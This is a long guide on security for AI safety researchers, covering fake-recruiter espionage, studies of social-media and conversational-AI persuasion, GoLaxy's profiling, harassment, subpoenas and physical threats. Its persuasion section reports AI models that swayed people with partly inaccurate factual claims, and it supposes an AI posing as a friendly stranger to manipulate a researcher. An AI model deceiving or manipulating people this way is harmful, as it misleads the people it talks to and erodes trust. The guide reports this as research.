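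OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to draft emails from "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong firm, to American state officials and policy analysts. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile and asked for an email based on that person's career. The drafts flattered the recipient, offered generous pay for vague work and proposed a video call. One user also asked how to install software for swapping faces live, so seeing a recruiter on camera is weak evidence of who they are. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone had replied.

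*Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026), a brief from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), reports that someone claiming to work for the same firm, Nimbus Hub, soon offered $10,000 to a staffer on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The staffer told his supervisors, and the committee let him continue the conversation to learn about the operation's methods. FDD had identified the firm's website the previous November in a network of more than 100 suspicious domains, so public exposure evidently didn't end the operation. In June the FBI seized websites used for similar activity, according to FDD (2026).

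These approaches are common. FDD (2025) collects official estimates that China used LinkedIn and similar sites to target at least 10,000 Germans, more than 4,000 French citizens and more than 20,000 Britons. These totals don't show how many people accepted, but some did. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who ran a fake consultancy for Chinese intelligence, collected more than 400 résumés, over 90 percent of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. A Chinese agent posing as a headhunter contacted Kevin Mallory, a former US intelligence officer, on LinkedIn and then recruited him.

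### The closest case to AI safety

No public case appears to involve a fake recruiter approaching an AI safety researcher. The closest is in the same 2025 FDD memo, which described four apparently fake firms that shared a server with a real Chinese company. One, Dustrategy, called itself a headhunting firm and listed an AI researcher among its "case studies", which it later removed. Another copied part of its self-description from RAND and its web design from a New Jersey roofing company.

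Max Lesser, the analyst who uncovered the network, said it was targeting "former government employees and AI researchers", The Japan Times (2025) reported. The published evidence that it targeted AI researchers is thin. It consists mainly of that one web page and doesn't identify any AI researcher the firms contacted, though people who accepted money would have good reason to keep quiet. TA419, which impersonated real experts, did target AI policy specialists, but it was trying to steal their passwords.

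Anyone who gets an attractive offer can ask who the client is, look up the company's registration and call someone there on a number found independently. A researcher who writes paid reports can also say at the start that they will use only public information. A real client may be disappointed, but an intelligence officer will probably lose interest or offer more money. An offer of more money at that point is a good reason to report the approach.

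### The argument for leaving social media

In 2023 a LessWrong user called trevor made a much broader claim, that social media could be used to control what AI safety researchers think. The argument has four steps:

1. **Platforms can experiment on millions of people.** A *multi-armed bandit* is an algorithm that tries many options, measures the results and shifts towards whatever works best. A platform could use one to find combinations of posts that push people's thinking in a chosen direction, without anyone understanding why they work.
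2. **Personal data makes the results more precise.** Platforms can record how fast each user scrolls past each post. Hacked devices might add facial expressions, eye movements and heart rate. Whatever worked on similar people would then predict what will work on a particular target.
3. **Status can put ideas off limits.** People avoid ideas that they associate with people they look down on. A government or platform could therefore suppress an idea by making its most visible supporters ridiculous, which is a clown attack. The post calls this human tendency a zero-day in the brain.
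4. **The community should cut its exposure.** AI safety researchers work on a technology that powerful governments and companies are competing over, so somebody will probably use these methods against them. They should give up social media feeds, cover their webcams, read on paper and keep smart devices out of the bedroom.

The author was more than 70 percent confident that clown attacks are common and that governments or intelligence agencies use them deliberately, and more than 90 percent confident that the human brain is highly vulnerable to them. In the comments, the author put the chance of the AI safety community coming under heavy, repeated and damaging attack by 2033 at about 30 percent. The author suspected intelligence agencies and the largest technology companies, because only they have enough data, and explicitly excluded OpenAI.

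The post puts the burden of proof on people who think their minds are safe. But it also concedes that a world with this technology would look much like a world without it. If so, the general state of the world isn't evidence that the technology exists, and the argument depends on whether each step is sound.

### How readers responded

One commenter replied that basically nothing in the post was true. The commenter argued that the vulnerability is hardly new, since people have always been able to discredit an idea by having the wrong person voice it, and that humans are much more robust than software. A zero-day can give an attacker total control of a computer, while junk food, which exploits a weakness in human appetite, might make someone eat 5 percent more. Another reader thought total control was too high a standard, because religions, parties and nations already direct much of what people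 do using ordinary methods.

A more sympathetic commenter thought it about 70 percent likely that someone had deliberately carried out a clown attack, and suggested the ridicule of the Covid-19 lab-leak theory as a possible example. But they saw no evidence that such attacks were widespread or that AI companies used them. They also noted that public attitudes were moving in the opposite direction from what the clown attack theory would predict, since the heads of the major AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI and journalists were mocking the idea less.

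Others pointed out that activists routinely attack the silliest supporters of an opposing view without any coordination. The author agreed, but replied that this makes a real attack very easy to hide. That may be true, but it also means that a ridiculous supporter is not evidence of an attack. Another worry was that if AI safety seems to require paranoia, people may avoid the subject altogether, which would achieve an attacker's aim without an attack.

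### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Facebook had already run the kind of secret experiment that the first step describes. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that in January 2012 the company hid some positive or negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 people for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). For the height of adult men, that is about a millimetre and a half.

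Larger changes to the feed also did little in 2020. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave a random half of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the sites and saw more political content, but the researchers found no significant change in their polarisation or political knowledge.

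In a companion experiment on 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Their paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reports no measurable change in eight attitudes and rules out shifts larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

These results have two weaknesses. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking system around the election to show less untrustworthy news, so the ordinary feed in the comparison contained less of it than usual. American voters had also mostly made up their minds about the candidates by then.

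Experiments on X found clearer effects. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 users who installed a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The extension used an AI model to find posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, then moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two and a half points colder. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation to run the experiment.

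Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were about seven percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party allegiance didn't change.

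Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after it was switched off. This may also help explain why the 2020 studies found so little, since they only tested what happens when people stop using an algorithm that has already shaped their habits.

The first step is therefore partly right, since whoever ranks a feed can shift some opinions by a few points within weeks. But the participants in these experiments were ordinary users answering questions about politics, and few had a professional's knowledge of the subject. An evaluator's view of evaluations would probably be harder to change than a casual reader's view of a foreign president.

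### Whether personal data makes persuasion stronger

Platforms can learn a lot about their users. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell used Facebook likes to predict the personalities of 86,220 volunteers, and the predictions were slightly more accurate than those of the volunteers' friends. Facebook said the same year that it had started to measure how long people spend looking at a post, so the claim about scrolling data is also sound.

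The evidence on facial expressions supports the argument less. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the research and concluded that a face is an unreliable guide to emotion. People scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl for other reasons. An algorithm might find subtler patterns, but there is no public evidence that a platform secretly collects webcam video to detect users' emotions.

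It is also unclear how much a detailed profile helps with persuasion. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported that matching Facebook ads to people's personalities produced up to 40 percent more clicks, in experiments that reached about 3.5 million people. Other researchers objected that Facebook's software had chosen who saw each ad, so the groups weren't properly comparable. The ads were also for products such as cosmetics, and getting someone to click on one takes less persuasion than changing a considered belief.

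The best tests come from conversations with AI models. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on nearly 77,000 British adults who discussed political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive set-up moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, far more than any feed experiment did. In follow-up tests a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Filling replies with factual claims increased persuasion much more, but about 30 percent of the claims in the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate.

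*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 US election. A model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about ten points.

One trial does support the idea that personal data matters. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it had no significant advantage. The British trials were about 85 times larger, so their finding deserves more weight, although the two experiments used personal data differently.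 Current models are much more capable than the ones in these trials and may make better use of personal data.

Participants in these trials had agreed to discuss the issue with someone for several minutes, unlike a person scrolling past a post. A long private exchange with a friendly stranger therefore seems a more plausible way to manipulate a researcher than a carefully arranged feed. The stranger could be an AI model, and could have found the researcher on LinkedIn.

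### Whether ridiculous supporters can kill an idea

The claim about status has some experimental support. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, about whether atomic submarines were feasible, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, the trusted sources shifted the opinions of a net 23 percent of readers, and the distrusted ones a net 7 percent. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument but stopped connecting it with its source.

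A disliked messenger can also make people dislike an idea. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), the political scientist Stephen Nicholson found that Americans turned against a policy when they heard the other party's leader supported it.

Governments have also planned to discredit people online. Slides from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2014, suggested writing a blog post while posing as one of the target's victims. This tactic attacks a person, but no published case shows an agency promoting an idea's foolish supporters to make AI safety researchers avoid it.

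Making an idea look foolish to the public may not work well against AI safety researchers, many of whom took up the idea that AI could cause human extinction when most people still considered it science fiction. They may be more sensitive to their status within their own circle, so an attacker would do better to make an idea look foolish to their colleagues. Readers can protect themselves by finding out who makes the best case for an idea they have dismissed and reading that person's argument before deciding.

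### From a small average to a chosen person

An average shift of two points could mean that everybody moved two points, or that one person in ten moved 20 and the rest didn't move. The average also doesn't show who moved. An attacker who wants to change one particular researcher's mind needs to know what works on that researcher.

Small effects are also hard to detect in a small group. An experiment with two equal groups needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. For an effect of 0.02, like Facebook's in 2012, that is 40,000 people per group. The roughly 1,100 full-time staff of AI safety organisations would make two groups of 550, enough to detect only effects of about 0.17 or more. Anyone who wanted to tune a feed to this community would therefore have to test most ideas on other people and hope that the results carried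 over, although AI safety researchers are reportedly unusual compared with the people in the data.

Changes in belief are also hard to measure. A bandit algorithm learns quickly from clicks because it can measure them within seconds. A person may reveal a belief about AI policy only in a remark at a meeting six months later. The algorithm could instead track whether the person likes certain posts, but people can like a post without changing their minds.

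Steering may still be possible. A platform can observe the same person thousands of times, which reduces the noise. The published experiments lasted weeks, while people use these sites for years, and private experiments could be much larger than the public ones. These are reasons the effect might be bigger than anyone has measured, but they don't show that it is. The author's 90 percent confidence goes well beyond the available evidence.

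Small effects can matter when they reach enough people. In 2010 Facebook showed about 60 million American users a message about voting that included photos of friends who had voted. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) found that the message made users about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. An effect of this size could decide a close election, but it would be almost useless to someone who needed one particular person to vote.

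### GoLaxy's profiles of Americans

Leaked files show that at least one company wants to tailor propaganda to individuals. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson published an archive of material from GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Lawfare, the files describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates fake personas. The Record reports that generative AI then produces messages to suit the profiles.

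Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Axios couldn't verify the documents at the time, and GoLaxy denied the claims. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that the company also had profiles of over 5,000 Taiwanese accounts and maps of Taiwan's government institutions that recorded their political leanings.

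In an article from Vanderbilt University (2025), Goldstein described the ability to tailor messages to individuals as something that "hasn't been done before". The files are good evidence that the company wanted to do this and had collected data for it, but much weaker evidence that it worked. Profiling people doesn't by itself change their minds, and a company that sells influence has a reason to make its product sound impressive.

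GoLaxy's known operations were aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. It had not run a campaign in the United States, according to a New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, says that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and didn't yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Most systems in the Chinese industry still relied on human operators. Ohlberg warns against both exaggerating and underestimating the impact of such companies, which seems right. The published accounts don't report how many people changed their minds or any targeting of AI safety researchers, though some researchers could be among the unnamed thought leaders.

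Other influence operations have struggled to find an audience. OpenAI described one that used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about the arrest of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts usually got fewer than ten reactions, although some regional news sites published its articles. In a Russian operation, some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The posting account's popularity seemed to matter more than the use of AI. A trusted researcher's account is therefore valuable to a propagandist, which is another reason to protect it with a security key.

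### What to change, and what it costs

The risks of a public profile and a slanted feed need different measures. Researchers can limit the first by removing personal details from their profiles and the second by switching to a chronological feed.

| Choice | Effect on attackers' research | Effect on the feed's influence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the site | Stops new posts, but copies of old ones may remain | Ends it on that site | Lost readers, contacts and news |
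| Use a chronological feed | None | Probably small for existing users | Important posts are easier to miss |
| Set a time limit | None | Less exposure | Some missed conversations |
| Separate public and reading accounts | Hides some interests and contacts | None by itself | Upkeep, and mistakes that link the two |
| Check important beliefs offline | None | Protects the beliefs that matter most | An hour or two for each belief |

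**Leaving social media** has benefits whether or not it controls people's minds. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid people to give up Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The break freed about an hour a day and made them slightly happier and less polarised, but it also reduced their knowledge of the news by about 0.19 standard deviations.

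For people who leave social media, losing contacts may matter more than losing news. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar et al., 2022) analysed experiments on more than 20 million LinkedIn users and found that fairly distant acquaintances helped people find new jobs more than close contacts did. A student trying to enter AI safety would lose much more by leaving LinkedIn than a senior researcher who is already well known.

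The benefit of social media reach is easy to overestimate, at least for academic papers. In a controlled experiment, Branch and colleagues (2024) had scientists with large followings tweet about randomly chosen papers. The tweets increased downloads, but three years later the researchers could detect no increase in citations. Someone trying to influence legislators or the public has more to lose by leaving social media, because those readers rarely search for papers. Anyone who leaves may want to keep the account, locked and empty, so that an impersonator can't take the name.

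A chronological feed takes a minute to turn on, but the X experiment suggests that it does little for people whose followed accounts already reflect the algorithm's choices. People who switch may also want to unfollow any accounts they wouldn't choose again.

Time limits are an easy compromise. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave about 2,000 Americans an app that let them set daily limits. It reduced their social media use by 16 percent, or a little over 20 minutes a day. Deleting a social media app from the phone and using the site only on a computer serves a similar purpose, and also removes a source of location data.

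**Separate accounts** suit people who need a public presence but don't want to reveal what they are reading about. The public account can show finished work and a contact address, while the second is used only to follow people. The accounts need different email addresses, and neither should have access to the phone's contacts. The platform can probably still link them, so this protects only against strangers. Some sites also forbid second accounts or false names.

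**Checking important beliefs offline** is the most useful measure against a slanted feed, whether or not the slant is deliberate. Before changing jobs, funding a project or abandoning a research direction, a researcher can write down the reason and where they first heard it. If the reason is "everyone seems to think so", they can ask three people who don't read the same feed, or look for a survey. A feed is a particularly poor guide to what colleagues believe, because it shows the few who post the most.

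The blogger should stay on social media, since most of their readers are there, but could limit their use to half an hour a day. The policy analyst should keep a LinkedIn profile with a hidden contact list and be careful with offers to pay for reports. The evaluator can stop reading X for the three weeks of testing, but should keep posting at the usual rate to avoid signaling a release.

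## Preparing for harassment, legal demands and physical threats

Some adversaries want to embarrass, exhaust or frighten their targets, so unlike spies, they want to be noticed. Targets tend either to ignore all of it or to treat every hostile post as an attack. Neither works well, because a critical article, a subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony) and a petrol bomb need different people to deal with them.

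| What is happening | Who handles it | First step | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the work | The author | Check whether it is right | Calling it harassment |
| Organised hostile publicity | One spokesperson | Correct factual errors once | Arguing with every post |
| Harassment | A friend or colleague of the target | Save the evidence and screen the messages | Leaving the target to read everything |
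| Legal demand | A lawyer | Note the deadline and stop deleting | Replying alone, or not at all |
| Threat or violence | The police | Get people to safety | Waiting for certainty |

Criticism and harassment can be hard to tell apart. *Risky Research*, a 2025 guide by Marwick, Kaufman and colleagues for the Association of Internet Researchers, describes "networked harassment", in which each person may send only one or two messages but the target receives a flood. Any single message might pass for blunt criticism. The guide also warns that people sometimes call legitimate criticism "harassment". It helps to ask whether the messages are about the work or about the person's home, family or body, and whether they keep coming after the point has been made.

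Criticism from colleagues can damage a career more than abuse from strangers, because colleagues decide who gets hired. If an accusation is correct, Marwick et al. advise apologizing honestly and trying to repair the harm. If it is wrong, they think silence is usually better than a defensive public statement. That seems right for accusations about conduct, but an evaluator whose numbers are under attack should publish the evidence.

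### A hostile article about AI safety evaluators

On 21 September 2026 the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against online censorship, published a long attack on the AI safety field. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety evaluators to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation. It describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, philanthropists subsidise the journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. It criticises METR for its closeness to Anthropic, its work with RAND, and its chief executive's support for open borders.

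Some of this is fair, because readers of an evaluation should want to know who paid for it and who invests in whom. The chief executive's views on immigration are irrelevant to whether METR's tests are sound, but they give a partisan audience a reason to dislike the person who runs them. All of it is lawful political speech, and METR would have no grounds to ask a platform or the police to step in.

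The danger is that some readers or officials may act on the article. Disinformation researchers faced similar accusations, and Marwick and colleagues recount that US Representative Jim Jordan then sent congressional subpoenas to some of them, while activist groups sued others. An organisation that appears in an article like this one should therefore look for a lawyer while it still has time to choose one carefully.

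An organisation can publish its funders and its conflict-of-interest policy before anyone demands them. If an article about it contains a factual error, the organisation can post one short correction on its own site. Institutions usually tell researchers to say nothing, but Marwick and colleagues point out that a false claim is much harder to correct once it has circulated for a while. A colleague should tell any staff member named in the article about it before they hear elsewhere, and someone other than that staff member should read the public inbox for a couple of weeks.

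### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop its conversion into a for-profit company. OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena groups that had criticised the conversion. NBC News counted at least seven subpoenaed nonprofits, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

One was Encode, which had three full-time staff and had worked on SB 53, the California AI safety law with the whistleblower protections. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later released the nine requests, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed. Several asked about links to Musk, to Meta or to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Others went much further:

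- the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or any change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating

Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog The Midas Project, received a similar demand at his door in Oklahoma. He said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

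Calvin called the subpoena an attempt to intimidate critics under the pretext of the Musk case. He said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. Johnston suspected OpenAI wanted to bury his group in paperwork in the weeks before two state attorneys general ruled on the conversion.

Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine in litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was paying for the campaign against it. He said that requests for "all" documents are standard and that the lawyers on each side then negotiate them down. He also said that deputies often deliver papers as a part-time job, and that this one had phoned Calvin beforehand. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also claimed OpenAI had never opposed SB 53.

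Kwon's explanation doesn't fit all the recipients, though he is right that first drafts of subpoenas are often too broad. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, listed three other nonprofits that received subpoenas but had filed no brief in the Musk case. Like Encode, they had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them, so he wasn't neutral, but anyone can check who filed a brief. He also said that Encode's brief had already disclosed its funding. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

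This does not prove that anyone at OpenAI set out to frighten its critics. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had never seen a company behave this way in 20 years of covering such cases, but he thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. The effect on a group of three people is much the same whether or not the intimidation was intended. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life.

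Calvin's lawyers objected in writing to handing over private communications, and he says OpenAI never answered. Landymore writes that, according to Johnston, insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after the press reported on its subpoena. No insurer has publicly confirmed the reason. Small advocacy groups should still buy liability insurance before they become controversial, and ask whether the policy pays for answering a subpoena, since some cover only lawsuits against the policyholder.

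### What to do when a legal demand arrives

In American civil cases, a lawyer for one side can issue a subpoena without a judge reading it first, so the recipient shouldn't assume that a court has approved every request in it. But a court can punish a recipient who ignores a subpoena.

1. **Record how and when it arrived, and find the deadline.** In federal court the recipient of a demand for documents usually has 14 days or less to object in writing.
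2. **Call a lawyer before replying to anyone.** An employee should remember that the employer's lawyers work for the employer. Marwick and colleagues make the same point about universities, whose lawyers may tell a student to drop a project because that is the cheapest way to remove the risk. They suggest law school clinics and groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation for people who can't pay.
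3. **Stop deleting.** This applies to disappearing messages, automatic deletion in email and Slack, old phones, and the personal accounts of anyone who used them for work.
4. **Tell everyone who may hold relevant material to keep it**, in a short written notice. They shouldn't discuss the case in new messages, because those may have to be handed over too.
5. **Let the lawyer narrow the demand.** The lawyer can object to parts of it, negotiate with the other side or ask a judge to cancel it.

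American courts expect people to preserve relevant material once they reasonably expect to be in a lawsuit, which can be before any legal papers arrive. For someone who isn't a party to the case, the duty often starts with the subpoena, but a group can seldom tell in advance whether it will be a party. So a group that routinely deletes files to limit what a stolen laptop would reveal has to stop as soon as a legal demand looks likely, even if the material is embarrassing or names a source. Its lawyer can then argue for keeping the material confidential.

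Deleting relevant messages could turn a weak case against the group into a strong one. If a judge finds that someone deliberately destroyed messages to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the messages were damaging. In 2023, a federal judge let jurors draw a similar conclusion about Google, which had let employees' chats vanish after 24 hours during a dispute with the games company Epic, and Google lost the case. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

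Orderly records make it cheaper to respond to legal demands. A group that keeps its funding agreements in one folder and its conversations with officials in another can answer a narrow question about funding without having a lawyer read everything. Deleting records on a written schedule, long before any dispute, is also much less likely to look to a judge like destroying evidence than a burst of deletion in the week a subpoena arrives.

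A researcher's promise of confidentiality doesn't bind a court. Historians at Boston College recorded former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups and promised them control over the release of the tapes. British authorities investigating a 1972 murder asked for the recordings, and a US court held that the government could compel researchers to share them, as Marwick and colleagues describe. They cite a study that found most such demands end without the researcher giving up participants' information, so a demand is worth fighting. But a policy analyst who has written down an official's name can't guarantee that official's anonymity.

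In the US and some other countries, anyone can use public records laws to request the emails of people who work at public universities, including messages from outsiders. Marwick and colleagues suggest moving sensitive discussion to personal computers and private accounts, but admit that this may break university policy. It also may not keep the messages private, because California's supreme court ruled in 2017 that messages about public business can be public records even on an employee's private account. A phone call is better for a conversation that doesn't need a record.

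### Threats and attacks on AI companies

On 10 April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. He had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and threatened to burn down the headquarters (Semafor, *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI*, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Police in this case found a list of names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

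In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat and told staff to take off their badges when leaving and not to wear its logo. Anthropic has begun to report threats to police departments around the country.

Many safety researchers work in these buildings, so arson would endanger them too. Some people will also blame safety organisations for the attack, even though AI safety groups condemned it, and a few of those people may be abusive. The suspect had recently written of his fear that AI would "lead to human extinction", Semafor noted, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

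People in the community may also be the first to hear that someone is planning violence. When deciding whether to report a threat, Marwick and colleagues ask whether it is aimed at a specific person and whether it mentions a place, a time and a method. A message with those details should go to the police the same day. Someone who is only despairing about AI probably needs a call from a friend. Whoever runs a forum or chat group should know in advance which moderator makes this decision, because in a large group everyone can assume someone else has already called the police.

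### What Anthropic monitors

In September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw wrote in the American Prospect that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to track activists who oppose rapid AI development. Other outlets repeated the claim, some in stronger terms. The claim rests on three kinds of evidence.

One source is a 2025 podcast interview with an Anthropic security manager. The manager described how Samdesk, a company that detects risks from public information, warned that a protest in a city an executive was visiting would start early. With an hour's notice, the security team took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance. Another source is a job advert for an intelligence specialist to track threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism", with a salary of $180,000 to $230,000 a year. The rest of the information comes from newspapers, including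 Anthropic's statement to the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process".

This shows that Anthropic watches for protests near its executives and offices and keeps files on some individuals, as most large companies with threatened executives probably do. It doesn't show that Anthropic keeps files on peaceful critics. The phrase "pre-crime" in the headlines is the Prospect's, not Anthropic's, although the company's security staff did talk about becoming "predictive". Still, an advert that lists activism with terrorism gives activists a reason to ask what information the company collects and how long it keeps it.

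Anthropic hasn't answered that question in public and didn't respond to the Prospect's request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a Turkish news report, says in its summary line that the company rejects the allegations, but it quotes no denial.

The reports also describe a man who told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic told the San Francisco police but refused to give them the messages. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026), police didn't arrest the man, who said he had been joking. Eric Goldman, a law professor, had some sympathy for the company, which could face heavy liability if it didn't report a threat and someone died. He expected that, as public hostility grows, AI companies will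 report more people who pose no danger.

Organisers of a lawful protest should assume that the companies concerned read their public announcements, which most organisers want people to read anyway. They can keep participants' names and phone numbers off public pages, and shouldn't plan the protest with a chatbot run by the company they are protesting against.

### A guide to retaliation by AI companies

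The anonymous EA Forum post *How to Stay Healthy and Well When an AI Frontier Lab Doesn't Like You* reports that the leader of an AI company made a veiled threat, saying that other people might do unpredictable things out of love for the company. It also reports attempts to compromise the author's digital and physical security. Several large law firms then turned the author down, apparently because an executive had already consulted each of them and created a conflict of interest.

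The post names no company and includes no documents, so outsiders can't check its claims. The story about law firms is plausible, since people in bitter divorces sometimes use the same trick. Other parts are conjecture. The author suggests that investors, private intelligence contractors or fanatical supporters might act against critics, and hints that Suchir Balaji didn't die by suicide. Balaji was a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. His parents dispute that, but nobody has produced evidence that a company was involved.

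The public record shows AI companies putting pressure on critics through contracts, jobs and courts. OpenAI has subpoenaed critics. Until 2024, it also had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their shares in the company. It backed down after a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, exposed this. A critic of an AI company is therefore much more likely to need a lawyer than a bodyguard. One author says a bodyguard costs a low four-figure sum per day.

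Much of the practical advice is good regardless. The author recommends getting written confirmation that a law firm has no conflict of interest before telling it anything important. The author also recommends choosing a licensed therapist over a community coach, because the law requires therapists to keep confidences, and urges people under pressure to stay close to old friends, since isolation makes the pressure harder to handle.

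Two pieces of advice could backfire. The author argues that waiting for proof is dangerous because "the absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence". That reasoning would justify any precaution, and someone who moves house and suspects every new acquaintance badly disrupts their life over a threat that may not exist. The author also gave some friends an encrypted archive of sensitive material and others the password, so that the information would survive if anything happened. Sharing a company's confidential documents with friends can break a contract, weaken a whistleblower's legal protection and draw the friends into a lawsuit. Giving a lawyer only the relevant material achieves most of the same purpose, though lawyer-client privilege covers what the client tells the lawyer and doesn't make a copied company file secret.

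### Taking a home address off the internet

Most people who want to frighten someone at home start with a search engine. In the invented risk table, the blogger's greatest risk was a published address, and two days' work a year halved it. Marwick and colleagues recommend doing this work in the weeks before publishing anything controversial:

1. **Search as a stranger would.** Look up the name, phone number, old usernames and address, including on people-search sites such as Whitepages and Spokeo. Check old CVs, abandoned accounts and the Internet Archive. A friend who is good with computers will often find something more.
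2. **Opt out of the data brokers**, the companies that collect and sell personal details. Each has its own form. Free lists on the web link to more than 50 of them and rank them by importance.
3. **Fix the sources.** Brokers copy from property records, voter rolls and company filings, so a deleted listing can return. A nonprofit that registers at its founder's flat publishes that address every year. A post office box or a registered agent solves this for future filings.
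4. **Include the household.** A partner's profile or a parent's listing can give away the same address, especially if the surname is rare.
5. **Repeat the search every few months.**

Paid services will send opt-out requests to data brokers. Consumer Reports tested several in 2024 and found that they removed only about a third of listings overall within four months, while opting out by hand removed about 70 percent. The two best services did almost as well as opting out by hand, and one of them cost about $20 a year. California residents can use a free state website that sends one deletion request to every registered broker. Brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026.

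No one can remove every trace of their home address, because neighbours know it and so do delivery companies whose databases can leak. The aim is to make it hard enough to find that an angry person can't do it in an evening.

### When somebody publishes it anyway

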